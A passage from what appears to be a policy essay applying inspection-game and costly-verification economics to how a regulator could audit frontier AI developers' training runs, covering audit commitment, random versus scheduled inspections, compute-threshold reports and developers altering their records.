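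If the inspector can't commit, the inspectee violates in the first period two-thirds of the time and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector can commit, the inspectee obeys in the first period. But if the inspector uses its only inspection in that period, the inspectee is certain to violate in the second, so the inspector still loses 1/3 on average. A regulator with a fixed number of audits a year would have the same problem in December if it had used them all by November. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device. The chance of an inspection would then never fall to zero.

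A legislature could also fix the audit budget. If the regulator can spend the money only on audits, and must pay outside auditors in advance with no refund, it saves nothing by cancelling an audit. But a fixed budget doesn't fix the audit probability. A budget of 0.5 buys a 25% chance of audit when c is 8, but only 22.4% if c rises to 10, and that shortfall is enough to bring violations back to 20%.

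Fixing the audit rate in law avoids this problem because the regulator must carry out the audits whatever they cost. But the regulator can still cut the cost of each audit by making it less thorough, and it would fully comply with a law that only counts audits. To prevent this, the legislature would have to specify what an audit includes, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

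In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator sets pollution limits for a firm and can pay to learn how clean the firm's technology is. It can bind itself to the limits but not to the inspections. When it ought to inspect, it therefore commits to a limit so strict that the firm will refuse to operate unless the regulator inspects. The regulator then gains nothing by skipping the inspection, so it inspects.

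In Ahmadzadeh's model the firm's own report triggers the inspection, but in the AI example a public draw could trigger it. The law could bar the release of any model the draw picks until an auditor has reported on it. If the regulator skipped the audit of a compliant developer, it would cause a needless hold, which costs the regulator 5. When c is 8, the regulator spends an average of 2 for each run it audits, so it would rather audit, and this holds until c reaches 20. Outsiders could also easily check whether the rule was followed, because they would only need to know whether a model had been released without an audit report.

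Another way to remove the temptation is to have one body order audits and another carry them out. German banking supervision works this way, according to Achim and Knoepfle. The European Central Bank or the federal supervisor BaFin schedules the audits and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, conducts them, so the body that decides on an audit doesn't bear its cost. They warn that handing all oversight to a contractor doesn't help, because the contractor would have the same reason to skip inspections. Reimbursing the regulator for each audit is also difficult, because the regulator still gains by skipping audits if the payment is too low, and gains by carrying out unnecessary ones if it is too high.

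The bar on release seems the most promising of these remedies for frontier AI. It works with a small number of developers and lets everyone check the regulator's promise to audit, which nobody could otherwise do. However, a regulator under pressure might grant exemptions, so the law would have to rule these out too.

### Inspections that the developer can predict

A regulator without any of these devices may still keep auditing if it deals with the same developers year after year. Achim and Knoepfle worked out how well such a regulator can do. In their model, a firm pays to stay compliant, but events outside its control sometimes put it in breach anyway. Only the firm sees when this happens, and it reports its condition to the regulator, which can impose fines and pay for inspections. The firm can also leave for good, which limits how severely the regulator can punish it.

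In this model, if the regulator cannot bind itself to audit, the cheapest arrangement in which the firm always makes its best effort and reports truthfully is inspection at regular, predictable intervals. The firm pays no fines while it reports that it is compliant. When it admits a breach, it pays one fine immediately and further fines until it has fixed the breach, and the regulator stops inspecting in the meantime. The immediate fine is larger the closer the next inspection is. Without that increase, a firm in breach would keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the inspector arrived.

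The regulator knows in advance what each inspection will find. It inspects anyway because the firm can see whether the inspector turned up on the expected date. If no inspector comes, the firm concludes that nobody is watching, stops making an effort and leaves. That outcome is worse for the regulator than carrying out the inspection.

Random inspections can't improve on this unless the regulator can commit to them. The firm can't tell whether the regulator skipped an inspection or the random draw didn't select one. The regulator would also have to be equally willing to inspect on any of the possible dates, so it could do just as well by choosing one of them.

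When the regulator can bind itself to audit, random inspections cost less than regular ones. A firm that knows the date of the next inspection can neglect its duties and count on being compliant again by then. It can't do this if an inspection may come at any moment. Random inspections also make the immediate fine unnecessary. That fine leaves even an honest firm worse off, so the firm has less to lose when an inspection exposes a false report.

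The difference can be large. Suppose the firm's effort costs 1 a year, the worst possible punishment is 20, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. About once a year, an event occurs after which the firm has a 90% chance of being compliant if it is making an effort and no chance if it isn't. With these invented numbers, Achim and Knoepfle's formulas require regular inspections about every 20 months, but random inspections only every 6.4 years on average.

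Regular inspection works only because compliance lasts. If a firm's condition changes very quickly, the next inspection won't reveal today's neglect, and the cost of regular inspections grows without limit. This suggests that a scheduled audit would deter an AI developer from leaving model files poorly secured, because an auditor could still find the weakness months later. It would do less to deter the developer from skipping a safety test during a run, unless the run left lasting evidence.

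Achim and Knoepfle suggest that a regulator of many firms can get the benefits of random inspection by inspecting a fixed share of them and publishing the results. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. With that many inspections, anybody could see if the agency had stopped. Even 400 training runs would be enough to judge an audit rate of 25%, since the number of audits would fall between 83 and 117 about 95% of the time. Frontier developers carry out too few large runs for this to work, so choosing which runs to audit by a public random draw would be more convincing than publishing a record of past audits.

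### Auditing in order to learn

A regulator might also keep auditing because it wants the data. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an authority that watches a large population in which opportunities to break a rule come and go, as when somebody discovers a tax loophole and the government later closes it. The authority learns that an opportunity exists only by catching somebody who uses it, so if it stops looking, it won't notice when the opportunity returns.

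In this model, an authority that could commit would monitor just above the level that deters offenders, and nobody would offend. Without commitment, the outcome depends on how the authority uses its data. Che and colleagues found that a short-sighted authority, which monitors only when the present risk justifies the present cost, does no better in the long run than one that ignores its data. The short-sighted authority stops monitoring a group as soon as the group appears safe, so it never learns anything that would change its decision.

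A far-sighted authority also values information it could use later, so it monitors more than the present risk justifies. Potential offenders who understand this offend less, which means the authority's interest in future information partly substitutes for a binding promise to monitor. Larger penalties also reduce offences under a far-sighted authority, whereas under a short-sighted one they leave the offence rate unchanged, as in Tsebelis's argument.

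There are good reasons to doubt that the regulator's wish for data would sustain audits of frontier AI. The authority in the model learns only from the violations it finds, so it would lose interest in monitoring if everybody complied. Its wish for data can therefore reduce violations but not eliminate them. The effect also disappears if potential offenders see the same detection records as the authority, because they then adjust their behaviour to its current beliefs. An AI developer knows what auditors found in its own runs. Che and colleagues also assume that each offender is too small to affect future monitoring, but a single violation by a large AI developer could change the regulator's whole programme.

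This remedy also conflicts with the use of public records. By publishing its findings, a regulator proves that it is still inspecting, but it also gives developers the data it would have to keep private. Publishing only the number of audits would reveal less.

A model with a single long-term partner is closer to the AI case, and its results are less encouraging. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study an inspector that can't commit, can't impose fines and inspects only to learn. Its partner might be a foreign supplier or a government that receives conditional aid. After every inspection there is a period with no oversight. A partner that has just passed makes no effort during this period, and the inspector's trust declines until random inspections resume. If the inspector could commit and inspection was worthwhile, it would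 inspect at a steady rate and the partner would always make an effort. A regulator that audits mainly to learn should therefore expect developers to become careless after a clean audit.

### When information drives the developer away

The calculations for the AI example assume that the developer trains its model under this regulator whatever happens. If it can leave, cheaper information can make the regulator worse off. Young and Belmonte show how this can happen with a game in which the watched player can opt out. The buyer's payoff comes first:

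| | Watched player picks 1 | Watched player picks 2 | Watched player opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer picks 1 | 4, −1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer picks 2 | 0, 2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The buyer wants to match the watched player's number, and the watched player wants to avoid a match. If the buyer has no information about the watched player's choice, both choose between 1 and 2 at random. The buyer then gets 2 on average and the watched player gets 0.5, which is better than the 0 it would get by opting out. If the buyer always knew the watched player's choice, it would match every time. The watched player would lose 1 by taking part, so it would opt out and both would get 0.

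When the buyer has a probability I of learning the choice, the watched player gets 0.5 − 1.5I from taking part. This reaches zero at I = 1/3, the turning point. Below it, the watched player always takes part and the buyer benefits from the information. At the turning point, the watched player begins to opt out, and it does so more often as information gets cheaper. With the cost function from the AI example, the results are:

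| Price of certain information (c) | Probability of learning the choice | Chance that the watched player opts out | Buyer's payoff | Watched player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information available | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 2.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 50% | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 0.39 | 0 |

Once c falls below about 2.6, the buyer would be better off if no information were for sale. As Young and Belmonte observe, it would like to avoid the information, or to bind itself to ignore what it learns and keep choosing at random. Simply promising to ignore the information wouldn't work, because once the buyer knows the other player's number, it gains by matching it. The buyer would also benefit from a binding limit on its purchases, so commitment is valuable here too, but this time it means committing to look less. If c is 1.5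 and the buyer could commit to a probability just under 1/3, the watched player would always take part and the buyer would get about 2.5 instead of 1.17.

The AI example as it stands doesn't have this problem. In Young and Belmonte's game, the watched player loses no matter which number the buyer discovers. But a developer that complies loses nothing when an audit confirms that it complied, so more audits give it no reason to leave.

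That changes if audits are a burden for compliant developers. Suppose each audit lowers a compliant developer's payoff by 3, because it delays the release and exposes trade secrets, and that the violator's loss of 12 already includes this burden. Complying is then less attractive, so the deterrence threshold rises from 25% to 4/13, or 30.8%. At that rate, audits lower a compliant developer's payoff by about 0.92 per run on average. If the developer gains less than this from the run, compared with training the model elsewhere or not at all, it will leave. The regulator could prevent some of these departures by binding itself to ignore part of what it sees. For example, auditors might report only whether the developer kept the rule, and be legally required to keep everything else secret.

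Cheaper inspections can cause similar damage even if nobody formally leaves. In their work on trust and oversight, Achim and Knoepfle found that when inspections become cheap, the inspector may inspect so much that the partner gains little from the relationship and so has no reason to work to preserve it.

A developer may also leave because its training run is profitable only if it breaks the rule. In Ahmadzadeh's model, such a firm can reject the regulator's terms, which may mean closing, relocating or never entering the market. The regulator deliberately sets terms that drive out the firms that would be too costly to accommodate. An AI regulator should be satisfied if the developer abandons an unsafe run, but much less so if the developer moves the run to a country without audits and releases the model anyway, since the public would bear the same risk and the regulator could not stop it.

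How easily a developer can leave the regulator's jurisdiction depends on when it learns about the audits. Before a training run begins, it can choose where to train the model, but leaving halfway through may mean writing off computing time it has already paid for. This gives the regulator a reason to promise light audits and impose heavy ones later. A developer that anticipates this might leave at the start, so a law that guarantees a minimum audit rate may also need to set a maximum.

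## Auditing according to what the developer reports

In the examples so far, the regulator audits every training run with the same probability because every developer reports that it ran the required tests. Under other rules, reports might differ. For example, a developer might have to state how much compute a run used, and would benefit more from some answers than from others. The regulator can then read the report before deciding whether to audit, and audit some answers more often than others.

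Economists study this situation with models of costly verification, in which one party reports a private fact and the other can pay to learn the truth. Here the regulator pays to check the developer's report, whereas in an Oracle Game it buys a chance to learn what the developer did. An audit still always reveals the truth, and in most of these models the regulator announces its audit probabilities in advance and must keep to them.

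### Why random audits can be cheaper than certain ones

The theory began with loans and insurance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties, such as an investor and a firm with a risky project. The firm's income is uncertain, and only the firm can see it. The investor can pay to learn that income without error, and the two agree beforehand which incomes to verify.

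If the investor doesn't verify a report, the payment can't depend on it, because the firm would always choose the report with the smallest payment. The firm therefore pays a fixed sum whenever the investor doesn't verify. Townsend proved that, under several assumptions about costs, the best contract has the investor verify only low incomes. This resembles ordinary debt, in which the firm either repays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

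That contract verifies every report of low income, which is more than is needed to keep the firm honest. Suppose a firm earns either 10 or 50 and owes the investor 5 or 30 respectively, and a firm caught lying loses everything. A firm that earned 50 keeps 20 if it is honest and 45 if it reports 10 and isn't caught. If the investor audits low reports with probability p, a liar keeps 45(1 − p) on average, which falls to 20 when p is about 56%. The investor can therefore skip about 44% of these audits and the firm will still tell the truth. A firm that dislikes risk would stay honest with even fewer audits. Townsend used a similar two-income example to show that random audits can leave both sides better off.

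Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, applied the idea to taxation. In their model, a tax collector wants money from a person whose wealth it doesn't know, and both care only about average payoffs. For each level of reported wealth, the collector sets the audit probability and the payments before and after an audit, but it can never pay a person more than it takes from them. In an efficient scheme, payments rise with wealth and the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises. Audits are generally random, and some audited people get rebates.

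Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article from 1986, compares this scheme with a simpler one. The economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde had shown that a tax office does better by auditing everyone who reports an income below a cutoff, and no one above it, than by auditing at random. High earners can then safely report any income down to the cutoff, and the tax office audits only people who have no reason to lie. Border and Sobel's gradual scheme is more efficient than both the cutoff and random audits.

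Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, extended these results to any audit cost that rises with the audit probability, as it does in the AI example. They also found that an efficient scheme needs no random audits if and only if it collects what a debt contract would. Under such a contract, anybody with less than a fixed amount hands over everything, and everybody else pays the fixed amount.

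Their analysis also explains the rebates. A rebate after an audit goes only to people who told the truth, because the audit has exposed the liars. A rebate without an audit would also reward undetected liars, so the collector should use it only once the rebate after an audit has reached its limit. When a government wants to redistribute income, random audits combined with rewards for honest taxpayers are also optimal under very general conditions. But Border told the Caltech magazine that he didn't expect rebates to become law, partly because it might be unfair to reward only some honest taxpayers, chosen at random.

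An AI regulator might find rewards easier to justify, as compensation for the burden of an audit. If that burden is 3 for a compliant developer, as in the earlier example, the deterrence threshold rises from 25% to 30.8%. A benefit worth 3 for passing the audit, such as a faster review of the next model, would bring it back to 25%. A benefit worth 7 would lower it to 20%, because compliant developers would then gain from being audited.

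### The condition for an honest report

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a general version for many agents who each report a type, such as an income bracket. An agent whose true type is i gets pay(i) for an honest report. If it claims to be type k instead, it gets pay(k) but loses pen(k) if an audit exposes the lie. Write p(k) for the probability of auditing a claim to be type k. The agent has no reason to lie if

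pay(k) − pay(i) ≤ p(k) × pen(k).

To deter a false report, the audit probability times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from the report. Das and colleagues mention that toll evaders in Virginia owe the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, someone who evades a $5 toll gains $5 but owes $105 if caught, so a detection probability of about 4.8% would be enough to deter them.

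The paper's worked example has two types of agent, who receive payments of 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming to be the higher type. A liar gets 2 if not audited and 2 − 4 = −2 if audited, which averages 2 − 4p, where p is the chance of an audit. An honest agent of the lower type gets 1, so agents are honest if p is above 25%.

The same numbers fit a compute threshold. Suppose a developer whose training run stays under the threshold can release its model freely and gets a payoff of 2. If the run goes over, the developer takes on safety duties that reduce its payoff to 1. If it claims that a run over the threshold stayed under, it escapes the duties but risks the penalty of 4.

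| | Run stayed under | Run went over |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports "under" | 2 | 2 − 4p |
| Developer reports "over" | 1 | 1 |

The regulator has to audit slightly more than 25% of the "under" reports. It doesn't need to audit the "over" reports, because a developer whose run stayed under would only lose by reporting "over". The tax office audits reports of low income for the same reason, since in both cases a liar would make the more favourable report.

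With several thresholds, the audit probability should rise as the report becomes more favourable to the developer. Suppose there are three tiers, worth 1, 2 and 3 to a developer from the heaviest duties to the lightest, and the penalty is still 4. The developer with the heaviest duties has the most to gain from lying. To keep it honest, the regulator has to audit just over 25% of claims to be in the middle tier and just over 50% of claims to be in the lightest. In simulations by Das and colleagues, the first few categories brought most of the benefit.

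The condition also implies that stricter rules require a higher probability of audit. If the duties above a single threshold become heavier, so that a developer with a large run gets 0.5 instead of 1, the developer gains 1.5 from a false report and the necessary audit probability rises to 37.5%. A legislature that tightens the duties without paying for more audits could end up with more false reports.

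The timing of an audit affects the penalty for a false report. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that a planner who audits before a decision can withhold the whole benefit from a liar, whereas one who audits afterwards can't take back what the liar has already enjoyed. An AI regulator that audits after release has a similar problem. If auditing late reduced the penalty from 4 to 2, the regulator would have to audit half of all "under" reports. If the penalty fell below 1, even auditing every "under" report would not deter false ones.

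How many audits the regulator saves depends on how many developers make unfavourable reports. If 12 of 20 runs stay under the threshold, the regulator needs just over 3 audits on average, compared with 5 if it audits all reports at the same rate. The saving could be much smaller in practice, because on Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's reports for 2026 would be the kind that needs auditing if the threshold were 10^26 operations.

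Audits also have to be light enough not to deter truthful reports. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) shows that people may claim less than they are due if proving a true claim is too burdensome. In the compute example, an audit burden above 4 would lead a developer with a small run to report "over" and accept duties that it didn't owe.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

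Even if honest reporting is an equilibrium under an audit policy, there may be another equilibrium in which people misreport. Bassetto and Phelan (2006) proved that the standard optimal tax scheme with random audits has a second equilibrium, a "tax riot", in which households under-report their incomes because they expect others to do the same.

A limited number of audits can have this effect. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, called it congestion. When the tax office has a fixed budget, one taxpayer's chance of an audit depends on what the others do. Suppose three developers stayed under the compute threshold and two went over, and the regulator can audit one "under" report at random. If both developers that went over lie, there are five such reports. Each liar faces a 20% chance of an audit and gets 1.2 on average, more than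 the 1 it would get by being honest. If only one lies, its chance of an audit is 25% and it gains nothing by lying. Each therefore gains from lying only if the other lies too. A second audit would remove that gain, because two liars would then each face a 40% chance of an audit and get only 0.4 on average.

Das and colleagues guard against such outcomes by assuming that agents always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. This assumption has the odd consequence that no audit probability is best in their two-type example. Half of the agents are of each type, an audit costs 1, and the auditor collects the penalties. When the audit probability p is above 25%, every agent is honest and the auditor gets 2 − p/2, which approaches 1.875 as p falls towards 25%. At exactly 25%, the agents are indifferent, so in the worst case they all claim the higher type and the auditor gets only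 0.25. From any p above 25%, the auditor would therefore gain by lowering it slightly, but would lose heavily by lowering it all the way to 25%.

This is a minor difficulty for a regulator, which loses little by auditing slightly too often but a great deal by auditing slightly too rarely. An audit probability of 26% gives 1.87, almost the unattainable maximum, while 24% gives 0.24.

Sometimes the auditor does better to tolerate lies. In this example, the auditor loses 4 from each false claim, but preventing false claims means auditing a quarter of all honest high claims. If fewer than one agent in 17 is of the lower type, the auditor loses more from the audits than from the lies. This would rarely be true for a frontier AI regulator if the harm is large. If the regulator lost 40 from each false claim, deterring lies would be worthwhile unless fewer than about one run in 160 exceeded the threshold.

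### Does the theory work for a handful of developers?

An auditor could adapt its audit probabilities to the pattern of reports, for example by auditing more when an unusual number of developers report that they stayed under the threshold. Das and colleagues proved that this brings the auditor no advantage over fixing the probabilities in advance. Their proof assumes that the penalty rises no faster, in proportion, than the payment, and that the population is so large that one agent's report has no effect on the overall pattern. Each agent therefore takes the audit probabilities as given, whether or not the auditor chose them after seeing the reports, so a fixed policy can produce any behaviour that an adaptive one can.

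The assumption is reasonable for millions of benefit claimants, but it fails for frontier AI. If three of five developers honestly report "under", one lie raises the share of "under" reports from 60% to 80%. Suppose the regulator knows from chip purchases that two of the five must have gone over the threshold, but not which two. It can announce that it will audit every "under" report if it receives more than three. A developer that lied alone would then certainly be audited and end up with −2, so all five report honestly and the regulator audits nobody. The threat is also fairly believable, because a fourth "under" report would prove that somebody had lied.

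A regulator that oversees only a few developers can therefore save a lot of money by adapting its audits to the pattern of reports, provided it has good outside information. If it is unsure how many runs went over the threshold, it will sometimes audit honest developers because unusually many runs really were small. Das and colleagues leave the case of finitely many agents to future work.

The basic condition for honesty doesn't depend on how many developers there are, since it compares one developer's gain with that developer's own risk. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) presents a complete audit policy that works even for a single agent. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores between 0 and 1 and the teacher can retest some students. The policy must make honesty each student's best choice whatever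 the others do, and it can't punish an honest student.

The best policy sets a cutoff and gives the cutoff grade, without a retest, to every student who reports a score at or below it. Above the cutoff, the probability of a retest rises with the reported score. With a cutoff of 0.4 and a grade of zero for students caught cheating, the teacher retests 20% of students who report 0.5, 50% of those who report 0.8 and 60% of those who report 1. A higher cutoff means fewer retests but more generous grades for weak students. Similarly, an AI regulator could do fewer audits if it lightened the duties on developers that admit to large runs, but this would reduce safety somewhat.

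*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, by Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), also deals with a finite group. Their decision-maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, and can't use payments or fines. In the best scheme, it checks a claim only if the claim is decisive, meaning the decision would be different without it. They suggest that the European Commission could do this when it reviews company mergers, by working out which claimed benefits would change its decision before verifying any of them. Likewise, an AI regulator that would require safety tests whatever the developer's compute figure, perhaps because of what the model can do, doesn't need to audit that figure.

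A regulator that can carry out only a set number of audits can still concentrate them on certain developers. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who can audit only some of the agents who want a share of a resource. Agents who claim more than a cutoff go into a pool, and the principal chooses at random which of them to audit.

Dealing repeatedly with the same developers further reduces the need for audits, but probably too slowly to help here. Dai and colleagues designed a scheme for repeatedly allocating a resource among the same few agents, with no fines and no prior knowledge of their needs. The planner punishes a lie through later allocations. The upper bound on the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds adds a roughly constant number of audits. But the bound also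 grows with the cube of the number of agents, which is 125 for five developers. The scheme becomes useful over thousands of rounds, and frontier developers may carry out only a few large runs a year.

### When the regulator decides after reading the report

All of these savings depend on the regulator keeping to its announced policy. The Caltech article describes a later model by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde in which the tax office decides whom to audit only after seeing the returns. It never audits people who report high incomes, but it audits some of those who report low ones, and some high earners falsely report low incomes.

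The compute example gives a similar result. Suppose half of all runs go over the threshold, an audit costs the regulator 1, and the regulator collects the penalty of 4 when it catches a false report. After developers report, an audit is worth its cost only if at least a quarter of the "under" reports are false. In equilibrium exactly a quarter are false, so a third of the developers with large runs lie. The regulator audits 25% of "under" reports, almost the same share as under a binding policy that would stop all lying.

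Some developers might report honestly on principle, but this would reduce false reports only if fewer than a third of the developers with large runs were willing to lie. If half were willing, a larger share of that half would lie, and the total would stay at a third of the developers with large runs. Similarly, in the tax model, a change in the share of people willing to cheat does not affect the number who do.

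A regulator that can't commit is therefore again in the same position as the buyer in an Oracle Game. If it can commit, it can audit less often when the penalty is larger. Das and colleagues show that doubling the penalty lets the auditor halve the audit probability without changing any agent's incentives.

How well a regulator can target audits using developers' reports also depends on the type of rule. Under a compute threshold, only developers above the threshold owe safety duties, and some will honestly report that they are above it. When a rule requires safety tests, few developers would admit to skipping them, so nearly every report is favourable and the regulator has to audit nearly all of them at the same rate. The two kinds of rule often go together. If a developer admits to a large training run, the regulator doesn't need to audit its compute figure, but the developer must then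 do the safety tests, and the regulator still has to check whether it did.

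## When the developer can alter the records

In the AI example so far, as in Young and Belmonte's Oracle Games, any information the regulator gets is correct. But an AI developer writes and stores its own records. If it has falsified a log, an auditor who reads the log gets a wrong answer.

### Information that can be wrong

In Solan and Yariv's model, a higher payment makes the buyer's signal more reliable, but the buyer can't tell when the signal is wrong. They found that when each player has two choices, the buyer acts on the signal as if it were certain. The AI example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose an audit gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the developer complied, and 20% of developers violate. A bad audit result raises the probability of a violation to 69%, and a good one lowers it to 2.7%. The regulator is better off holding a model whenever this probability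 is above 20%, so it holds after a bad result and accepts after a good one, as it would if audits were always right.

Solan and Yariv also found that, apart from special cases, the price of information determines only whether the buyer buys any, and the payoffs of the original game determine how much. In the AI example, by contrast, the audit probability rose gradually as audits got cheaper, until it reached the deterrence threshold. If Solan and Yariv's model describes audits better, a regulator might ignore several small price cuts and then go straight from no audits to a fixed level of reliability.

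Honest mistakes by auditors don't change the deterrence threshold much. Suppose the regulator has committed to an audit probability and accepts every model unless an audit reports a violation. If audits miss 10% of violations and wrongly accuse 10% of the compliant developers they check, and a compliant developer loses 2 when falsely accused, the threshold rises from 25% to about 28%. If the developer loses 12 instead, it rises to about 30%. Deliberate interference can do more damage because the developer chooses when to use it.

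### When the regulator suspects interference

*Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) studies a player who may be able to disrupt the signal its rival uses to monitor it. The main example is a country that could secretly build a nuclear weapon while a stronger rival considers attacking to stop it. The rival's intelligence service is right more than half of the time, but some countries can make its reports no better than a coin toss. Only the country itself knows whether it can do this. A country with this ability uses it only when it is building a weapon, because accurate intelligence is more likely to clear a country that isn't.

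The AI payoffs fit this model as a borderline case, because the regulator is equally satisfied with compliance and with a violation it stops. Suppose the regulator gets a free signal about every training run that is right 90% of the time, and some developers can reduce its accuracy to 50%. The regulator never holds a model after a good signal, and holds it after a bad signal with the probability in the table.

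| Share of developers able to disrupt | Holds after a bad signal | Violation rate if able to disrupt | Violation rate if unable | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | – | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 28% | 100% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 51% | 48% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 51% | 10% | 0% | 4.8% |

As Ma and colleagues found in general, a more suspicious regulator is harsher, and no type of developer violates more often. The overall violation rate still rises here, from 2.7% to 4.8%, because more of the developers can disrupt. The regulator's average loss rises from 0.54 to 0.95.

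A developer gains most from being able to disrupt the signal when the regulator doesn't suspect disruption. If only 2% of developers can disrupt it, one of them gets 1.75 per run on average, while a developer that can't gets −0.06. Once the share reaches 10%, both get −0.10. Developers that can't disrupt the signal are then worse off because the regulator's suspicion leads to needless holds.

Both sides would gain if the developer could prove it had given up the ability to disrupt. Ma and colleagues point out that a simple promise wouldn't be credible, because the ability is most useful against a regulator that believes the promise. The developer could make its promise credible by letting someone else store the records. In this example, even a developer that never intends to cheat benefits slightly from being unable to change its records.

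In this model, a more accurate signal usually helps both sides because it reduces mistaken attacks. That result depends on both sides knowing how accurate the signal is and how much the stronger side suspects disruption. In a variant where only the stronger side knew its level of suspicion, Ma and colleagues found a case in which it did better when it was more suspicious. *Entry and Espionage with Noisy Signals*, a study of industrial spying, finds instead that an established firm benefits when a potential competitor has a more precise spying system, but the competitor is worse off with a relatively good one, if both know how good it is. The AI example is closer to the nuclear case, since a needless hold hurts both the developer and the regulator.

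### How alteration raises the deterrence threshold

This section again assumes that the regulator has committed to an audit probability I and accepts every model unless it finds a violation. If the developer can't alter its records, it complies once I exceeds the 25% threshold. Altering records means changing logs, reports or other evidence so that an audit may miss a violation. Suppose alteration lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 and reduces the chance that an audit exposes a violation to 40%. These numbers, like the payoffs, are invented.

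The developer now has three options. Complying gives it 0. Violating openly gives it

4 − 16I,

as before. Violating and altering the records costs 0.5 whether or not an audit takes place, but reduces the chance of detection from I to 0.4I. The payoff is

4 − 0.5 − 16 × 0.4I = 3.5 − 6.4I.

The developer does better by violating and altering its records than by violating openly when 9.6I is more than 0.5, or when the audit probability is above about 5%. It also does better than by complying as long as 6.4I is less than 3.5, or the audit probability is below about 55%. The developer therefore violates openly below 5%, violates and alters its records between 5% and 55%, and complies only above 55%. If c is 8, the regulator would have to spend about 2.4 to deter violations, instead of 0.5.

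A regulator that didn't know about the alteration could easily misread its results. If it committed to an audit probability of 30%, to be safely above the 25% threshold, every developer would violate and 60% of its audits would find nothing wrong. It could also misread the detection rate. When the audit probability rises from 5% to 10%, the share of violations that audits catch falls from 5% to 4%, because the developer starts to alter its records. The share doesn't get back above 5% until the audit probability is about 13%.

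If alteration defeats 80% of audits, the payoff from violating and altering is 3.5 − 3.2I. This is still 0.3 when the regulator audits every run, so no audit probability deters the developer. In this example, audits alone cannot deter the developer once alteration defeats more than about 78% of them. Beyond that point, a larger audit budget would produce more clean reports on runs that broke the rule, without deterring violations.

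Alteration also changes what a regulator buys when it can't commit to an audit probability but can hold unaudited models. If every violator alters its records, an audit misses 60% of violations, so it saves the regulator an average of 1.6 instead of 4. With a c of 8, the regulator buys an audit probability of 10% instead of 25% and goes back to holding 23% of unaudited models. The violation rate remains 20%, and it starts to fall only when c drops below about 1.5, compared with 8 when records can't be altered. The possibility of alteration therefore leads to fewer audits in this case, although a regulator that could commit would need more.

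### Punishing alteration or improving the evidence

A regulator can respond by punishing alteration, by making the evidence harder to alter, or by raising the penalty for the violation itself. The table compares these responses, and its last column shows what it costs to reach the new threshold when c is 8.

| Version of the example | Developer alters records above | Developer complies above | Cost of deterrence |
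|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration possible | – | 25% | 0.5 |
| Alteration defeats 60% of audits | 5.2% | 54.7% | 2.4 |
| Same, with an added penalty of 8 for alteration | 7.8% | 36.5% | 1.1 |
| Same, with 8 added to the penalty for any violation | 3.5% | 36.5% | 1.1 |
| Better evidence, so alteration defeats 20% | 15.6% | 27.3% | 0.6 |
| Alteration defeats 80% of audits | 3.9% | never | – |

The added penalty for alteration lowers the threshold from about 55% to about 36%. Better evidence lowers it to about 27%, close to what it would be if alteration were impossible. The value of that evidence depends on the price of audits. When c is 8, the evidence saves the regulator about 1.8 per run, so the regulator should pay up to that much for it.

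Adding 8 to the penalty for any violation lowers the threshold just as much as adding it for alteration. But it also gives the developer a reason to start altering records at an audit probability of 3.5% instead of 5.2%. Economists have studied this side effect as detection avoidance. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine isn't always best when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, because some of the money spent on avoidance is a cost to society. Becker's recommendation of very large penalties and very few checks ignores that cost.

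Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests even though offenders commit more crimes. In the AI example, raising the audit probability never makes the developer violate more often, but it can still reduce the number of violations that audits catch, as it does between audit probabilities of 5% and 10%.

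Penalties for the cover-up have a similar weakness. Sanchirico (2006) argued in *Detection Avoidance* that they give offenders a reason to hide less, but also give those who still hide something a reason to hide it better. Suppose the developer could also make a more thorough alteration, which costs 1 and defeats 70% of audits. At an audit probability of 25%, it would choose the cheaper alteration, which has an average payoff of 1.9, against 1.8 for the thorough one. Adding a penalty of 8 for alteration reduces these payoffs to 1.1 and 1.2, so the developer switches to the thorough version. The share of violations that audits catch then falls from 10% to 7.5%. The penalty still helps a regulator that can audit often enough, because it lowers the threshold for compliance from 62.5% to about 42%, but a regulator that can't audit that often would catch fewer violations and deter none.

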